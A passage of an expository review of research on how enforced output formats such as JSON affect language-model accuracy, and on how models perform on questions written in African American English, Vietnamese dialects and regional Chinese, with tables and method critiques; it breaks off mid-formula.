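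| Jay | "Jay gains 12 an hour, so…", ending in 5 | 50% | 0% |

Blocking makes every output fit the schema, but it also doubles the chance of a bare "5". The model reaches the right answer 60% of the time with blocking, compared with 80% without it. A text field for reasoning, placed before the answer field, would avoid this drop in accuracy because the model could write "Jay gains 12 an hour" there.

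### How often models comply

In *The Format Tax*, Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) tested six open models of 3 to 32 billion parameters. When the prompt asked for one of four formats, 55.7% of replies were valid. Constrained decoding raised this to 92.2%. In theory it should give 100%, but a reply that reaches its length limit before the last bracket is still invalid, which may explain part of the shortfall.

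These were simple schemas with a field for reasoning and a field for the answer. Large schemas are much harder. *ExtractBench* (2026) had leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google copy data from PDF documents into JSON. On a financial-reporting schema with 369 fields, no model produced a valid output. In another subject area, 90% of outputs were valid but only 12.5% passed the content check.

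Some services reject a complicated schema before the model starts to answer. In tests on users' schemas for *ScrapeGraphAI-100k* (2026), the rejection rate rose from 4.5% for the simplest group to 91% for the most complex. Nearly all the rejected schemas exceeded a size limit or used a feature that the service didn't support.

The guarantee also depends on the software that does the blocking. *DConstrain* (2026) examined XGrammar, one such program, on 305 schemas. For 124 of them, a search found a complete JSON text that XGrammar accepted even though it broke the schema. The audit was targeted, so 124 in 305 isn't an estimate of how often XGrammar fails in general. *DConstrain*'s method couldn't handle 1,072 of 5,754 schemas.

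### When the answer comes before the reasoning

A model generates its reply in order, so if a schema puts the answer field first, the model has to answer before it writes out its reasoning, and that reasoning can only justify the answer already given.

In *Let Me Speak Freely?*, Tam, Wu and colleagues (2024) report a large drop in accuracy on the Last Letter task, where a model joins the last letters of four names, so "Ian Peter Bernard Stephen" gives NRDN. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 56.7% in free text and 1.8% in JSON mode, which makes a model return JSON but doesn't enforce a particular schema. The model put the answer before the reasoning in every JSON-mode reply.

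Leaving out the reasoning field can reduce accuracy in a similar way. Fan (2026), in *Capacity, Not Format*, gave four models 100 competition maths problems from the hardest level of a standard set. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 56.3% to 17.0% when the requested JSON had only an answer field, and returned to 58.7% when it also had a reasoning field. Two Claude models lost no accuracy with the answer-only version, perhaps because they wrote out their working before the JSON, which is possible when the prompt requests the format but not when strict constrained decoding enforces it from the first token.

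GPT-4o-mini did even worse when it had to submit its answer through a tool call. It sent only the call, without writing out any reasoning first, and its accuracy on the same problems fell from 60% to 10%.

The order also matters outside JSON. Jo (2026), in *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning*, asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 whether to walk or drive to a car wash 100 metres away. With a short prompt that made it set out the situation and the task first, the model recommended driving in all 20 runs. Jo then put the same steps into the long prompt of an interview-coaching product, which also told the model to lead with specifics. The model recommended driving in 0 of 20 runs with one version of that prompt and 6 of 20 with another. One reply began "Short answer: Walk." and then correctly explained that the car has to be at the car wash. This is only an illustration, since Jo develops the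 product, asked a single question and changed much more than the order.

### The dispute over *Let Me Speak Freely?*

Tam and colleagues started the dispute by comparing free text with JSON mode, with prompts that asked for JSON or two similar notations, and with a two-step method in which the model answers freely and then converts its answer. They averaged results over several wordings of each prompt. These are three models' scores on Last Letter:

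| Model | Free text | Prompt asks for JSON | JSON mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 65.4 | 77.0 | 0.7 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 56.7 | 25.2 | 1.8 |
| Llama 3 8B | 70.1 | 28.0 | 7.6 |

Tam and colleagues concluded that format restrictions weaken reasoning, and that stricter ones generally weaken it more. But they found that restrictions improved performance on some classification tasks. When Gemini had to choose one of 49 diseases for a patient, it scored 41.6% in free text and 84.9% in JSON mode, perhaps because the format limited it to the listed options.

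The reply came from .txt, a company that specialises in constrained decoding. Its chief executive co-wrote Outlines, a library for constrained decoding, and describes broken JSON as a failure of the interface between programs in Louf (2024), *Making model outputs dependable with structured generation*. The company has a commercial interest in showing that constrained decoding is harmless, but other people can check its objections because Tam and colleagues published their prompts and data.

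One objection in Kurt's *Say What You Mean* is clearly right. The prompt behind Llama's poor JSON-mode score included the instruction "You must use the tool" but didn't describe any tool, mention JSON or list the fields, whereas the free-text prompt explained exactly how to present the answer. The last column of the table is therefore weak evidence about the effect of JSON itself, and it is weaker still because GPT-3.5 tended to answer before giving its reasoning.

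The results in the middle column are harder to dismiss, because those prompts did specify the fields. But GPT-3.5's average of 25.2% has a standard deviation of 29 points across prompt wordings, so the wording mattered at least as much as the format.

Kurt also objects to the scoring. Tam and colleagues used another model, Claude 3 Haiku, to find the final answer in each reply. On one set of Llama's free-text replies, a strict search pattern found the right answer in 35%, Claude in 57%, and Kurt's own more flexible patterns in 61%. The strict figure is the relevant one for whether a program can read the output. Lenient scoring is fairer for judging content, because strict matching marks some right answers wrong, as it did in Hua and colleagues' experiments.

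Parsing errors also explain more of the original losses in accuracy than Tam and colleagues acknowledge. They say these errors weren't the main cause, which fits the results for GPT-3.5 and Gemini, whose JSON almost always parsed. But on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, Claude 3 Haiku fell from 86.5% in free text to 23.4% with a JSON schema, and 60% of its JSON replies couldn't be parsed. It scored 87.0% when the prompt asked for JSON without giving a schema.

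Kurt then ran Llama 3 8B again with better prompts. With constrained decoding, its score rose from 77% to 78% on GSM8K, from 73% to 77% on Last Letter and from 41% to 44% on Shuffled Objects, where the model tracks who holds what after a series of swaps. This is good evidence that constrained decoding didn't harm this model. It's weaker evidence for Kurt's claim that constrained decoding helps, because Last Letter has only 150 questions, so a gain of four points is just six more correct answers.

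Castillo (2024), in *Structured outputs can hurt the performance of LLMs*, noticed that some of Kurt's "unstructured" prompts also asked for JSON, so those comparisons tested only the effect of blocking tokens that would break the format, not the effect of asking for JSON. Castillo wrote prompts that asked for free text instead and again found no clear loss for Llama. GPT-4o-mini scored about the same either way on GSM8K and Last Letter, but on Shuffled Objects it scored 95.1% in free text and 89.8% with an enforced schema. With three worked examples in the prompt, it scored 92.7% in free text and 65.9% with the schema, a gap too large to be due to chance.

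Tam and colleagues had found smaller differences when they tested an enforced schema on GPT-4o-mini. Scores fell by 2.9 points on GSM8K and 1.1 on Shuffled Objects, and rose by 3.0 on Last Letter. All three changes are smaller than the standard deviation of the free-text scores across wordings. The largest losses of 2024 therefore came largely from poor prompts, unreadable replies and missing reasoning, but Castillo's result suggests that a format can still make answers worse when those faults are gone.

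### The cost of asking and the cost of enforcing

Lee and colleagues separated two ways a strict format might make answers worse, which the earlier dispute had mixed together. To measure the effect of asking for a format, they compared free text with answers to a prompt that requests one. They then added constrained decoding to that same prompt to measure any further effect of blocking tokens. The questions came from MATH-500, GPQA-Diamond and ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles. The formats were JSON, XML, Markdown and LaTeX.

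The six open models averaged 61.5% in free text, 57.3% when asked for a format and 55.7% when software enforced it. Asking for the format lowered the average by 4.2 points, and enforcing it took off another 1.6. The table shows each model's change from free text, averaged over the tasks and formats, with reasoning tokens switched off.

| Model | Free text | Format requested | Format enforced |
|---|---|---|---|
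| Qwen3-32B | 67.1 | −5.8 | −8.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 62.5 | −6.6 | −8.7 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 72.7 | −0.9 | −2.3 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 67.7 | −3.5 | −6.7 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 42.9 | −3.4 | −4.8 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 56.2 | −4.9 | −4.3 |
| GPT-5 nano (closed) | 61.9 | −5.2 | −8.0 |
| GPT-5.4 nano (closed) | 70.8 | +2.5 | −15.9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 (closed) | 78.6 | +1.2 | +1.6 (JSON only) |
| Grok 4.1 Fast (closed) | 72.9 | +2.5 | +4.3 (JSON only) |

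Chance can't explain the losses of the open models as a group. Of 144 comparisons between free text and a format, 72 showed a statistically significant loss and 4 a significant gain. Chance alone would produce about seven significant results, split between losses and gains. Scoring errors don't fully explain the losses either. Lee and colleagues found that their original scoring program missed right answers in structured replies to the maths problems, so they used a model as the judge instead. This reduced the average loss on those problems from 10.1 points to 6.6.

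The results for single questions are less certain. About 24% of the answers that were right in free text became wrong when the prompt asked for a format. Those changes alone would lower a score of 61.5% by nearly 15 points, but the average fell by only about 4, so many other answers must have changed from wrong to right. Lee and colleagues asked each question once per condition at a temperature of 1, so some of these changes would have occurred even between two runs with the same prompt.

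The three newer closed models did no worse on average when the prompt merely asked for a format, partly because they gained on ZebraLogic, where the fields may have prompted a more orderly solution. Without ZebraLogic, GPT-5.4 nano lost 1.4 points on average, while the other two still gained slightly. But when XML was enforced, GPT-5.4 nano lost 59 points on the maths problems because it filled the answer field with placeholders such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints." Its predecessor did well on the same prompt, and enforcing JSON caused no such drop. OpenAI may have trained the newer model for enforced JSON only.

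Two later studies disagree about the cost of blocking. Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, offer a proof that it does no harm if the prompt and the expected format stay the same. Let Y\* be the one right answer in the required form, and let Z₁ to Z_T be the total probability of the allowed tokens at each of its T steps. With blocking, the chance of Y\* becomes

P(Y\*) / (Z₁ × Z₂ × … × Z_T).

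Each Z is at most 1, so this chance can't fall. The proof is correct, but it assumes that the model has already finished reasoning, and it counts a right answer in the wrong form as wrong. In the snowball example, it accounts for the rise in bare "5"s from 30% to 60%, but not for the loss of replies that began with "Jay".

The experiments support the proof where its assumptions hold. On Last Letter, one model reasoned freely and a second extracted the answer from that reasoning, with or without blocking. Blocking raised accuracy by 2.8 to 5.8 points for all six Qwen models shown. But the blocking also used facts about valid answers, such as their type or length, so the format alone may not account for the gain.

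*Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) found that enforcing a format can reduce accuracy more than asking for it does. Asking for JSON changed the accuracy of three models by between −5.7 and +3.4 points. Enforcing it lowered accuracy by a further 1.2 points for Qwen3-8B, 4.4 for gpt-oss-20b (a noisy figure) and 25.3 for Llama-3.1-8B. The request therefore seems to matter more than enforcement for most open models, but a developer can't assume that enforcement is harmless for a particular one.

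### Elaborate schemas and short token limits

Fan argues that how much a format worsens a model's answers depends on the model's spare capacity. Requests for JSON are usually longer and more detailed than requests for free text, so Fan added a prose prompt as a control. It asked for the same things as the JSON schema, including the known values, the approach and a check of each step, but let the model answer in ordinary text. The table shows accuracy on the hard maths problems, averaged over three runs.

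| Model | Short free-text prompt | Detailed prose prompt | Detailed JSON schema |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.3 | 89.0 | 88.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 88.7 | 80.7 | 52.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 62.3 | 53.7 | 34.3 |

Detailed instructions alone lowered Haiku's score by 8 points, and the JSON format seems to have lowered it by another 28. Most of that loss occurred because Fan limited replies to 2,048 tokens, and 49% of Haiku's JSON replies reached the limit before they were complete. With a limit of 8,192 tokens, Haiku scored 84.0% with the same schema, only 4.7 points below its score with the short prompt. A developer with a tight limit would still see the larger loss because JSON replies are long, but that loss doesn't show that JSON confuses the model.

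GPT-4o-mini is better evidence for Fan's argument. None of its replies hit the limit, and its score with the JSON schema rose only from 34% to 36% when Fan raised the limit. Fan suggests that keeping track of brackets, field order and types competes with the maths. The long list of required fields might instead lead the model to a worse method. The experiment can't separate these explanations, because instruction length, number of fields and depth of nesting all increased together in the more complex schemas.

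The size of the schema mattered. With simple JSON that had one reasoning field and one answer field, both models did about as well as or better than in free text, even on hard problems. Haiku scored 90.3% and GPT-4o-mini 58.3%, compared with 86.0% and 59.0% in free text in that set of runs. With the full schema, they scored 55.3% and 36.3%.

Sonnet's steady score near 89% is less reliable than it looks. When Fan later repeated the test with the full schema, Sonnet scored 60% and 63%, down from 93% in the original batch. Fan attributes the drop to a change in how the company served the model. But Sonnet's scores in the other conditions stayed the same, so any such change affected only the full schema, and a user would experience it as a loss due to the format.

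Fan also tested Claude Opus 4.7, a much stronger model, on 133 problems from the AIME maths competition. Its accuracy fell from 96.2% in free text to 91.0% with JSON. Ten problems went from right to wrong and three from wrong to right, and a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 9% of the time. On GPQA-Diamond, Opus scored 4.0 points lower with JSON, which chance could also explain. The two results are statistically significant when combined, but Fan chose to combine them after seeing them. They are no longer significant when combined with a third test of 500 very hard questions, on which JSON made almost no difference.

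These results qualify *The Format Tax* less than Fan suggests. Lee and colleagues found almost no loss in recent closed models with simple schemas and a limit of 8,192 tokens. Haiku 4.5, which both studies tested, also lost nothing in Fan's experiment when the schema was simple. Fan adds good evidence that an elaborate schema or a short token limit can cause a large loss even in a recent closed model. The Opus result is a reason to test strong models on harder problems, but it doesn't yet show that they lose accuracy.

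### Reasoning first, formatting afterwards

If the harm comes from having to reason and format at the same time, separating the two should reduce it. Lee and colleagues had the open models answer in free text, then convert the answer to the required format in a second request. Compared with asking for the format at once, this significantly raised accuracy in 42 of 72 combinations of model, task and format, and lowered it in 2. Letting the models generate reasoning tokens before a structured reply raised accuracy in 43 combinations and lowered it in 11.

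After the second request, some scores were higher than in free text. Qwen3-8B, for instance, scored 7 points higher on GPQA. Conversion alone can't turn a wrong answer into a right one, so the second request may have given the model another chance to solve the problem, or made right answers easier for the scoring program to find. The recovery in scores therefore isn't an exact measure of how much the format had lowered them.

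Fan found a similar benefit within a single reply. Telling the model to think in ordinary text before writing the JSON raised Haiku's accuracy from 54.3% to 82.0%, compared with 89.0% in free text. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy rose from 37.4% to 56.7%, compared with 59.6% in free text. Opus 4.7 also scored higher on AIME with JSON, at 94.7%, when it used its built-in reasoning mode, but this gain was small enough to be chance.

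A second request roughly doubles the number of tokens and makes the user wait longer. It also helps less with writing than with reasoning. When Lee and colleagues asked for essays and other texts in LaTeX, a judge model rated Qwen3-8B's work 13.7 points lower than its free text, and still 10.1 points lower after they removed the markup. Writing freely first and converting afterwards reduced these losses to 6.1 and 2.5 points. Reasoning tokens alone hardly helped, perhaps because a model can use them to plan a text but still has to write it in LaTeX.

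## Do models answer less well when the question is in a dialect?

Most models do worse when the question is in a dialect, but how much worse depends on the dialect, the task and how researchers wrote the test questions. In the best-known test of African American English, GPT-4o's score fell by 11.6 percentage points, mostly because of one kind of task. In a test of six Vietnamese dialects, it fell by only about one point on average. Models also tend to reply in the standard variety even when they understand a dialect well, though it isn't clear that speakers always want a reply in dialect.

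A dialect has its own grammar and vocabulary, so its differences from the standard language are not mistakes. In African American English, which over 30 million people speak, "he be working" means that he works regularly, while "he working" means that he is working now. *Evaluating Large Language Models on conversational African American English* (De Timmerman, Demeester and Lefever, 2026) describes these rules and three others: a verb without its -s ("when he come down here"), "was" or "is" with a plural subject, and two or more negatives that express a single negation.

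Lin, Mao and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing Dialect Fairness and Robustness of Large Language Models in Reasoning Tasks*, built ReDial, a set of 1,216 questions in both standard English and African American English. This is one of its maths questions, divided into phrases:

| Standard English | African American English | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| John is raising money for a school trip. | John been raisin' money fo' a school trip. | "Been" without "has"; spelling that follows pronunciation |
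| He has applied for help from the school, | He done ask the school fo' help, | "Done" marks a finished action |
| which has decided to cover half the cost of the trip. | and they decided they gon' be coverin' half the trip cost. | "Gon'" marks the future |
| How much money is John missing if he has $50 | How much money John be missin' if he got $50, | "Be" instead of "is", and after the subject |
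| and the trip costs $300? | and the trip cost $300. | No -s on the verb |

In both versions the school pays $150 and John has $50, so he needs another $100.

### Three ways to write the questions

The easiest way to convert questions into a dialect is to use a program that applies grammar rules. The standard tools are VALUE, which produces African American English, and its successor Multi-VALUE, which covers many varieties of English. *Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks* (Pan, Choi and colleagues, 2025) illustrates Multi-VALUE with the sentence "She is always studying." One rule drops "is" and gives "She always studying." Adding the rule for habitual actions gives "She always be studying." The rules come from a database of grammar in spoken English, and the program applies each one with a probability based on how common it is in the dialect. A tester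 can convert thousands of questions this way, or switch on a single rule to measure its effect. But the program changes only grammar, so the vocabulary and idiom stay standard, and it can't process some sentences.

A language model can also do the rewriting. Zhou, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Disparities in LLM Reasoning Accuracy and Explanations*, gave a model 11 grammar rules with examples and told it to leave out spellings that imitate pronunciation. Speakers of African American English rated the results 7.97 out of 10 for realism, compared with 7.62 for an earlier converter. The risk is that the model writing the test questions may itself understand the dialect poorly.

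ReDial uses the third method, rewriting by speakers. Its 13 writers made each question sound natural to them but kept numbers, names and code unchanged. A second speaker checked that the result was natural, and people who don't speak the dialect checked that the essential information was still there. This method is slow, and each question reflects one person's habits. It also introduces changes unrelated to dialect, such as "tehn" for "then" in the instructions that came with the school-trip question.

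The choice of method affects the result. When Lin and colleagues applied Multi-VALUE's rules to the standard questions, the models' scores fell further as the rules became denser, but for all but one of the five models they tested, even the densest version generally did much less harm than the speakers' rewrites. They also compared the rewrites with misspelt standard English, using perplexity to match the two. Perplexity measures how unexpected a text of n tokens is to a model:

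PPL = exp(−(1/n) Σ log P(tokenᵢ)),

where P(tokenᵢ) is the probability the model gave to each token after reading those before it. A perplexity of 10 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it had ten equally likely tokens to choose from. For Llama 3.1 70B, the average was 9.4 for the standard questions and 17.5 for the dialect ones. The two larger models in this comparison did worse on the dialect questions than on misspelt questions that were equally unexpected.

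Lin and colleagues conclude that rules miss much of how people use the dialect, such as "wrap it up" for putting the answer between markers. That is plausible, but memorization could also explain part of the difference, because ReDial's questions come from seven public benchmarks, including GSM8K, and the models may have seen the standard versions in training. A speaker's rewrite removes most of the familiar wording, which a few grammar changes leave largely in place. Lin and colleagues renamed the functions in the programming tasks to reduce this problem. A third version, rewritten by people in casual standard English, would be a better control, but ReDial doesn't have one.

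### What ReDial found

The table gives the percentage of ReDial questions that each model answered correctly. "Step by step" means that the prompt told the model to reason before answering. The changes come from unrounded scores.

| Model | Standard English | African American English | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 89.2 | 86.6 | −2.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 86.5 | 81.0 | −5.5 |
| GPT-4o | 83.2 | 71.6 | −11.6 |
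| GPT-4o, step by step | 82.6 | 78.4 | −4.3 |
| GPT-4 | 67.8 | 61.2 | −6.7 |
| GPT-4, step by step | 70.6 | 59.0 | −11.5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 66.3 | 59.9 | −6.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | 48.9 | 48.0 | −0.9 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 38.8 | 27.4 | −11.4 |

Lin and colleagues compared the two versions question by question, and the loss was statistically significant for every model except Llama 3 8B.

Most of GPT-4o's loss came from ReDial's 240 planning tasks. One such task is to find the shortest time for a first fishing trip when some steps must follow others and some, such as buying a rod and buying bait, can happen at the same time. GPT-4o solved 78.3% of the planning tasks in standard English and 31.2% in the dialect, which accounts for about 113 of the 141 right answers it lost overall. On the other 976 questions, its score fell by only 2.9 points. With the step-by-step prompt, its planning score fell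 much less, from 76.2% to 66.2%. GPT-4o may therefore have understood most of the planning tasks in dialect but worked through them less carefully.

Some of the lower scores on programming tasks may come from models missing the instruction that names the function. The tests look for a function called python_function. GPT-4o treated the phrase "you gon' write a python function, python_function" as a general statement, not as an instruction to use that name. A program whose function has the wrong name fails every test even if it solves the problem. Microsoft's Phi-3 Small fell from 63.3% to 16.7% on one set of programming tasks. A drop that large is easier to explain by a missed instruction than by an inability to program. The failure still matters to users, but a clearer instruction might prevent it.

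All these models date from 2024 or earlier. The only reasoning model among them, o1-preview, lost less than the other stronger models, and only 1.7 points on planning. More than half of its overall loss came from LogicBench, a set of logic questions, where its score fell from 81.0% to 71.5%. Its results suggest that later reasoning models may lose less, but don't show that the problem disappears.

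### Knowledge questions

Zhou and colleagues gave seven models questions from MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions in 57 subjects, and from BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks. When the questions were in African American English, accuracy fell by an average of 11.0 percentage points in social science, 10.3 in the humanities, 7.3 in science and technical subjects, and 3.8 on the reasoning tasks. GPT-4 Turbo, the strongest of the seven, fell from 85.3% to 71.1% in social science but only from 63.8% to 62.0% on the reasoning tasks.

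Poor conversion into dialect may have caused part of these losses. When Zhou and colleagues converted the questions back into standard English, 93.7% kept their meaning. If the other 6.3% had become unanswerable, a model that normally gets 80% right would lose up to 5 points. This can't fully explain a loss of 14 points, but it could explain much of a loss of 7. The estimate is rough because the second conversion can also introduce errors, or hide those made by the first.

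Pan and colleagues used Multi-VALUE to convert questions from MMLU and two easier benchmarks into six dialects, and reported a loss of up to 20%. That figure covers only questions the model had first answered correctly in standard English. The same kind of selection probably inflated Codex's loss in the 2023 tests by Shi and colleagues. Gemma 2B, a small Google model, scored 34.1% on MMLU in both standard and Singaporean English. But 21.6% of its right answers became wrong in Singaporean English, so about the same number of wrong answers must have become right.

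GPT-4o-mini, the strongest of the three models, fell from 71.5% accuracy on MMLU to 68.7% in Singaporean English and 69.2% in African American English. The reported fall of 6.1 points in Chicano English comes from an unfair comparison between the score on the 6,772 questions that the program altered and the score on all 11,672. The altered questions may simply be harder. Only 4.8% of GPT-4o-mini's right answers became wrong in Chicano English, so the true fall must be smaller than 4.8 points.

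EnDive, a 2025 benchmark of five English dialects and 12 datasets, also found consistent losses, according to Tran, Chau and colleagues (2026), in *How Robust Are LLMs to Vietnamese Dialects?*

### Vietnamese and Chinese

Tran and colleagues wrote VialectBench to test whether the same happens in Vietnamese. Speakers rewrote 400 questions for six dialect groups, giving 2,400 versions. The questions cover four tasks: naming the emotion in a social media post, judging whether one sentence follows from another, finding an answer in a passage, and answering multiple-choice questions about a text. The table shows how scores changed, in percentage points, and how the perplexity of the dialect and standard versions compared, measured with a small Qwen model.

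| Dialect group | Region | Perplexity ratio | Average of ten models | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PNB | North | 0.93 | +0.42 | −0.2 |
| PNN | South | 1.49 | −1.81 | −2.0 |
| PNT4 | Da Nang to Binh Thuan | 1.90 | −2.44 | −0.3 |
| PNT1 | Thanh Hoa | 1.91 | −2.23 | −0.4 |
| PNT2 | Nghe An and Ha Tinh | 2.73 | −4.73 | −1.3 |
| PNT3 | Quang Binh to Hue | 3.33 | −6.17 | −1.9 |

The standard variety is close to northern speech, which explains why the northern group shows no loss. The loss closely tracks perplexity, so the models did worst on the dialects that looked least like standard text. All ten models lost accuracy on PNT3, so chance is unlikely to explain that loss. GPT-4o's results changed by at most eight questions in 400, which could well be chance.

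Most of the other models have 9 billion parameters or fewer, and some did much worse. Qwen2.5-3B lost 10.4 points on PNT3. Mistral 7B's score for finding answers in a passage fell from 54.3 to 30.5 with PNT2 questions. This task had the largest average loss, probably because models had to connect a question in dialect to a passage in standard Vietnamese. The smallest model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, scored exactly 33% on one task in the standard version and all six dialects, but a model would get the same score by giving the same answer out of three every time.

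VialectBench may overstate the loss on ordinary text because Tran and colleagues deliberately chose questions containing words that vary between dialects. A random sample would contain fewer such words.

In *RegioZH* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026), annotators from five regions wrote 2,607 new multiple-choice questions about local Chinese expressions instead of rewriting standard questions. A low score therefore shows that a model doesn't understand the expressions, not that dialect made it worse at a task it could otherwise do. An answer counts as correct only if the model picks exactly the right options.

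| Region | Average of 11 models | GPT-5.1 | DeepSeek-V3.1 | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | 60.9 | 77.6 | 81.9 | 83.4 |
| Mainland China | 58.1 | 81.0 | 78.8 | 85.6 |
| Malaysia | 54.2 | 71.9 | 73.6 | 78.1 |
| Hong Kong | 39.4 | 61.5 | 80.8 | 81.5 |
| Singapore | 31.5 | 57.7 | 42.7 | 79.5 |

People's scores vary little between regions, so the Singaporean questions don't seem much harder in themselves. GPT-5.1, the best model on those questions, still scored 22 points below people. It is the newest model from a leading American company in any of these studies, so RegioZH is the best evidence that gaps in regional knowledge persisted after the 2024 models.

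### Words, grammar, culture or a bad conversion?

Unfamiliar words seem to be the main problem in RegioZH. A model that classified the errors of three other models attributed 52% to 67% of them to regional terms. In Singapore and Malaysia, for example, the words for "kick a ball" can also mean Milo, a chocolate drink. In one question, a friend remembers always having one at the coffee shop as a child, and a reply that scolds the friend for playing football indoors misunderstands the term. But knowing a term isn't always enough to answer correctly. In the Singaporean questions that the Chinese model GLM-4 answered wrongly, it could still explain 40% of the local terms. The figure was 51% for questions from Mainland China, which contain about three such terms each.

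Gaps in cultural knowledge accounted for another 18% to 31% of the errors. One question from Hong Kong uses no special vocabulary but depends on knowing how public and private hospitals differ there. Translating it into standard Chinese wouldn't help a model that lacks this knowledge, so the error has little to do with the dialect itself.

Pan and colleagues offer the best evidence on grammar, because they applied one rule at a time. Three rules caused much of the drop in accuracy: using "it" in place of "there" in phrases such as "there is", leaving out a form of "to be" before a noun, and using "y'all" for "you". On questions where one of these rules applied, that rule alone produced at least 45% of the loss from the full dialect. They counted only questions that the model had first answered correctly, so some of the loss attributed to each rule would probably occur with any small rewording.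 But dropping "the" rarely lowered accuracy, which suggests that the specific rule matters too.

Sometimes the model is right to answer differently because the rewrite has changed the question. Lin and colleagues give an example in which someone sold 4 fewer boxes of apple pie on Saturday than on Sunday. The dialect version then says that on Sunday he sold "15 more boxes of apple pie". They count it as GPT-4o's mistake that it read this as 15 more than on Saturday. But this is the natural reading, and it contradicts the 4. The writer probably meant 15 boxes in total, in which case the error lies in the question. (Another of their examples is more convincing. Asked how many more films than books there are in a series with 8 books and 10 films, GPT-4o ignored the numbers someone had read and watched when the question was in standard English, but not when it was in dialect.)

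In VialectBench, two reviewers rated every rewrite, and they judged the meaning lost in 6.5% of ratings and only partly preserved in another 21.4%. Those shares are large next to the benchmark's average loss of 2.82 points. However, GPT-4o answered the rewritten questions nearly as well as the originals, which would be very unlikely if many of them had a different right answer. Faulty rewrites therefore can't explain most of the smaller models' losses. Testing a strong model or a group of speakers on the dialect version is a useful check for any dialect benchmark.

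### Do models correct the dialect?

A model that understands a dialect may still change a user's text towards the standard variety. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) tested this with 17,479 real tweets, which a Gemini model translated into standard English. The researchers split each tweet into an opening and a continuation, then measured whether six open models preferred the original continuation or the translated one. For example, a model could continue "But I ain't doing no dishes" with "Imma stay in my room" or "I'm going to stay in my room".

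After a dialect opening, all six models assigned lower perplexity to the standard continuations than to the dialect ones. This alone is weak evidence of a preference, since standard spelling is easier to predict in almost any context. When asked directly which continuation fitted better, four of the six models usually chose the standard one. DeepSeek's model chose each about equally often, and Gemma 3 chose the dialect continuation 63.4% of the time. But in a later part of the same study, the unmodified Gemma 3 chose it only 42.9% of the time, a difference too large to come from using another random sample of tweets. The test also measures which continuation a model prefers, not whether it changes what a user has written, so saying that the models "correct" dialect overstates the results.

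The same study asked each model whether a tweet was positive, negative or neutral. It compared the original dialect tweet with a standard translation and, to check the translation, a version converted back into dialect. When the two dialect versions received the same label, the standard version received a different one in 13% (Gemma 3) to 48% (Llama 3.1 70B) of cases. The high end of that range is mostly noise. The published figures imply that Llama labelled the two dialect versions differently for about 47% of tweets, compared with 53% for the original and its standard translation. For Gemma, the same two figures are about 3% and 15%. Gemma's results are therefore clearer evidence that the language variety itself affects the label, although translation can also soften a tweet's tone.

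De Timmerman and colleagues compared how well models recognise a dialect with how well they write it, using 100 excerpts from recorded conversations between African American speakers. Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning was the best at detecting five grammar features of the dialect, with an F1 score of 0.91 on a scale from 0 to 1. Without reasoning it scored 0.69, and GPT-4.1 mini scored 0.65. But when asked to continue the conversations, all the models used less of the dialect than the speakers had, and Gemini with reasoning used the least.

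It is unclear how much dialect a model should use in its replies. The people in the study used dialect features only about 106 times in 500 turns, so a single reply without any is normal. De Timmerman and colleagues also cite studies in which African American users disliked AI writing tools for failing to recognise their dialect and for trying to imitate it, and in which speakers rated chatbots lower the more dialect the chatbots used. It is reasonable to require every model to understand users who write in dialect, but whether it replies in dialect is better left to the user.

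Zhou and colleagues found that all seven models explained their answers in simpler language when the question was in African American English. On a common readability scale from 0 to 100, where higher means easier, GPT-4 Turbo's explanations rose from 40.5 to 48.5. A plainer answer to an informally worded question may be helpful, but it could also leave out detail that other users receive, which a readability score doesn't measure.

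### Remedies

Asking the model to reason step by step more than halved GPT-4o's drop in score on ReDial's dialect questions but made GPT-4's drop larger. Lin and colleagues also told models to rephrase each question in standard English before answering. This generally raised scores on both the dialect and standard versions, but the dialect scores stayed below the models' scores on the standard questions without the instruction. It also made the replies longer, so dialect speakers would pay more and still get worse answers.

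For local expressions, Zheng and colleagues told five models to act as experts on the region. Accuracy improved in 20 of 25 combinations of model and region, by an average of 3.8 to 3.9 points for Hong Kong, Malaysia and Singapore. The models must therefore have contained some relevant information that they didn't use without this prompt, but the gain is small compared with Singapore's gap. A prompt that made models reason about the regional clues in fixed steps helped in only 14 of the 25 combinations.

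Training on more varieties of English has had mixed results. In *DiaLLM*, Painter, Srirag and colleagues (2026) trained three small open models on about 20 million tokens of English from 18 regions, then gave them ordinary training on example answers. The table compares the models' scores on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, with their scores on a version that VALUE converted into African American English.

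| Model | Standard, before | Dialect, before | Standard, after | Dialect, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 68.4 | 56.1 | 64.0 | 65.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 52.9 | 43.2 | 49.3 | 43.8 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.8 | 52.8 | 50.8 | 43.7 |

The gap between the varieties narrowed for all three models, but only Qwen became much better at the dialect. Llama's gap narrowed mainly because its score on the standard variety fell, and Gemma got worse at both varieties. The gap alone is therefore not enough to judge a remedy, since it can narrow even when a model gets worse at the dialect.

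Other methods change what a model writes. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* used activation steering, which alters a model's internal calculations while it generates text. The researchers averaged the difference between the model's internal vectors after dialect openings and after standard ones. This gives a direction v in each layer. In the four layers that seemed to matter most, they then added the direction to every vector h:

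h′ = h + βwv,

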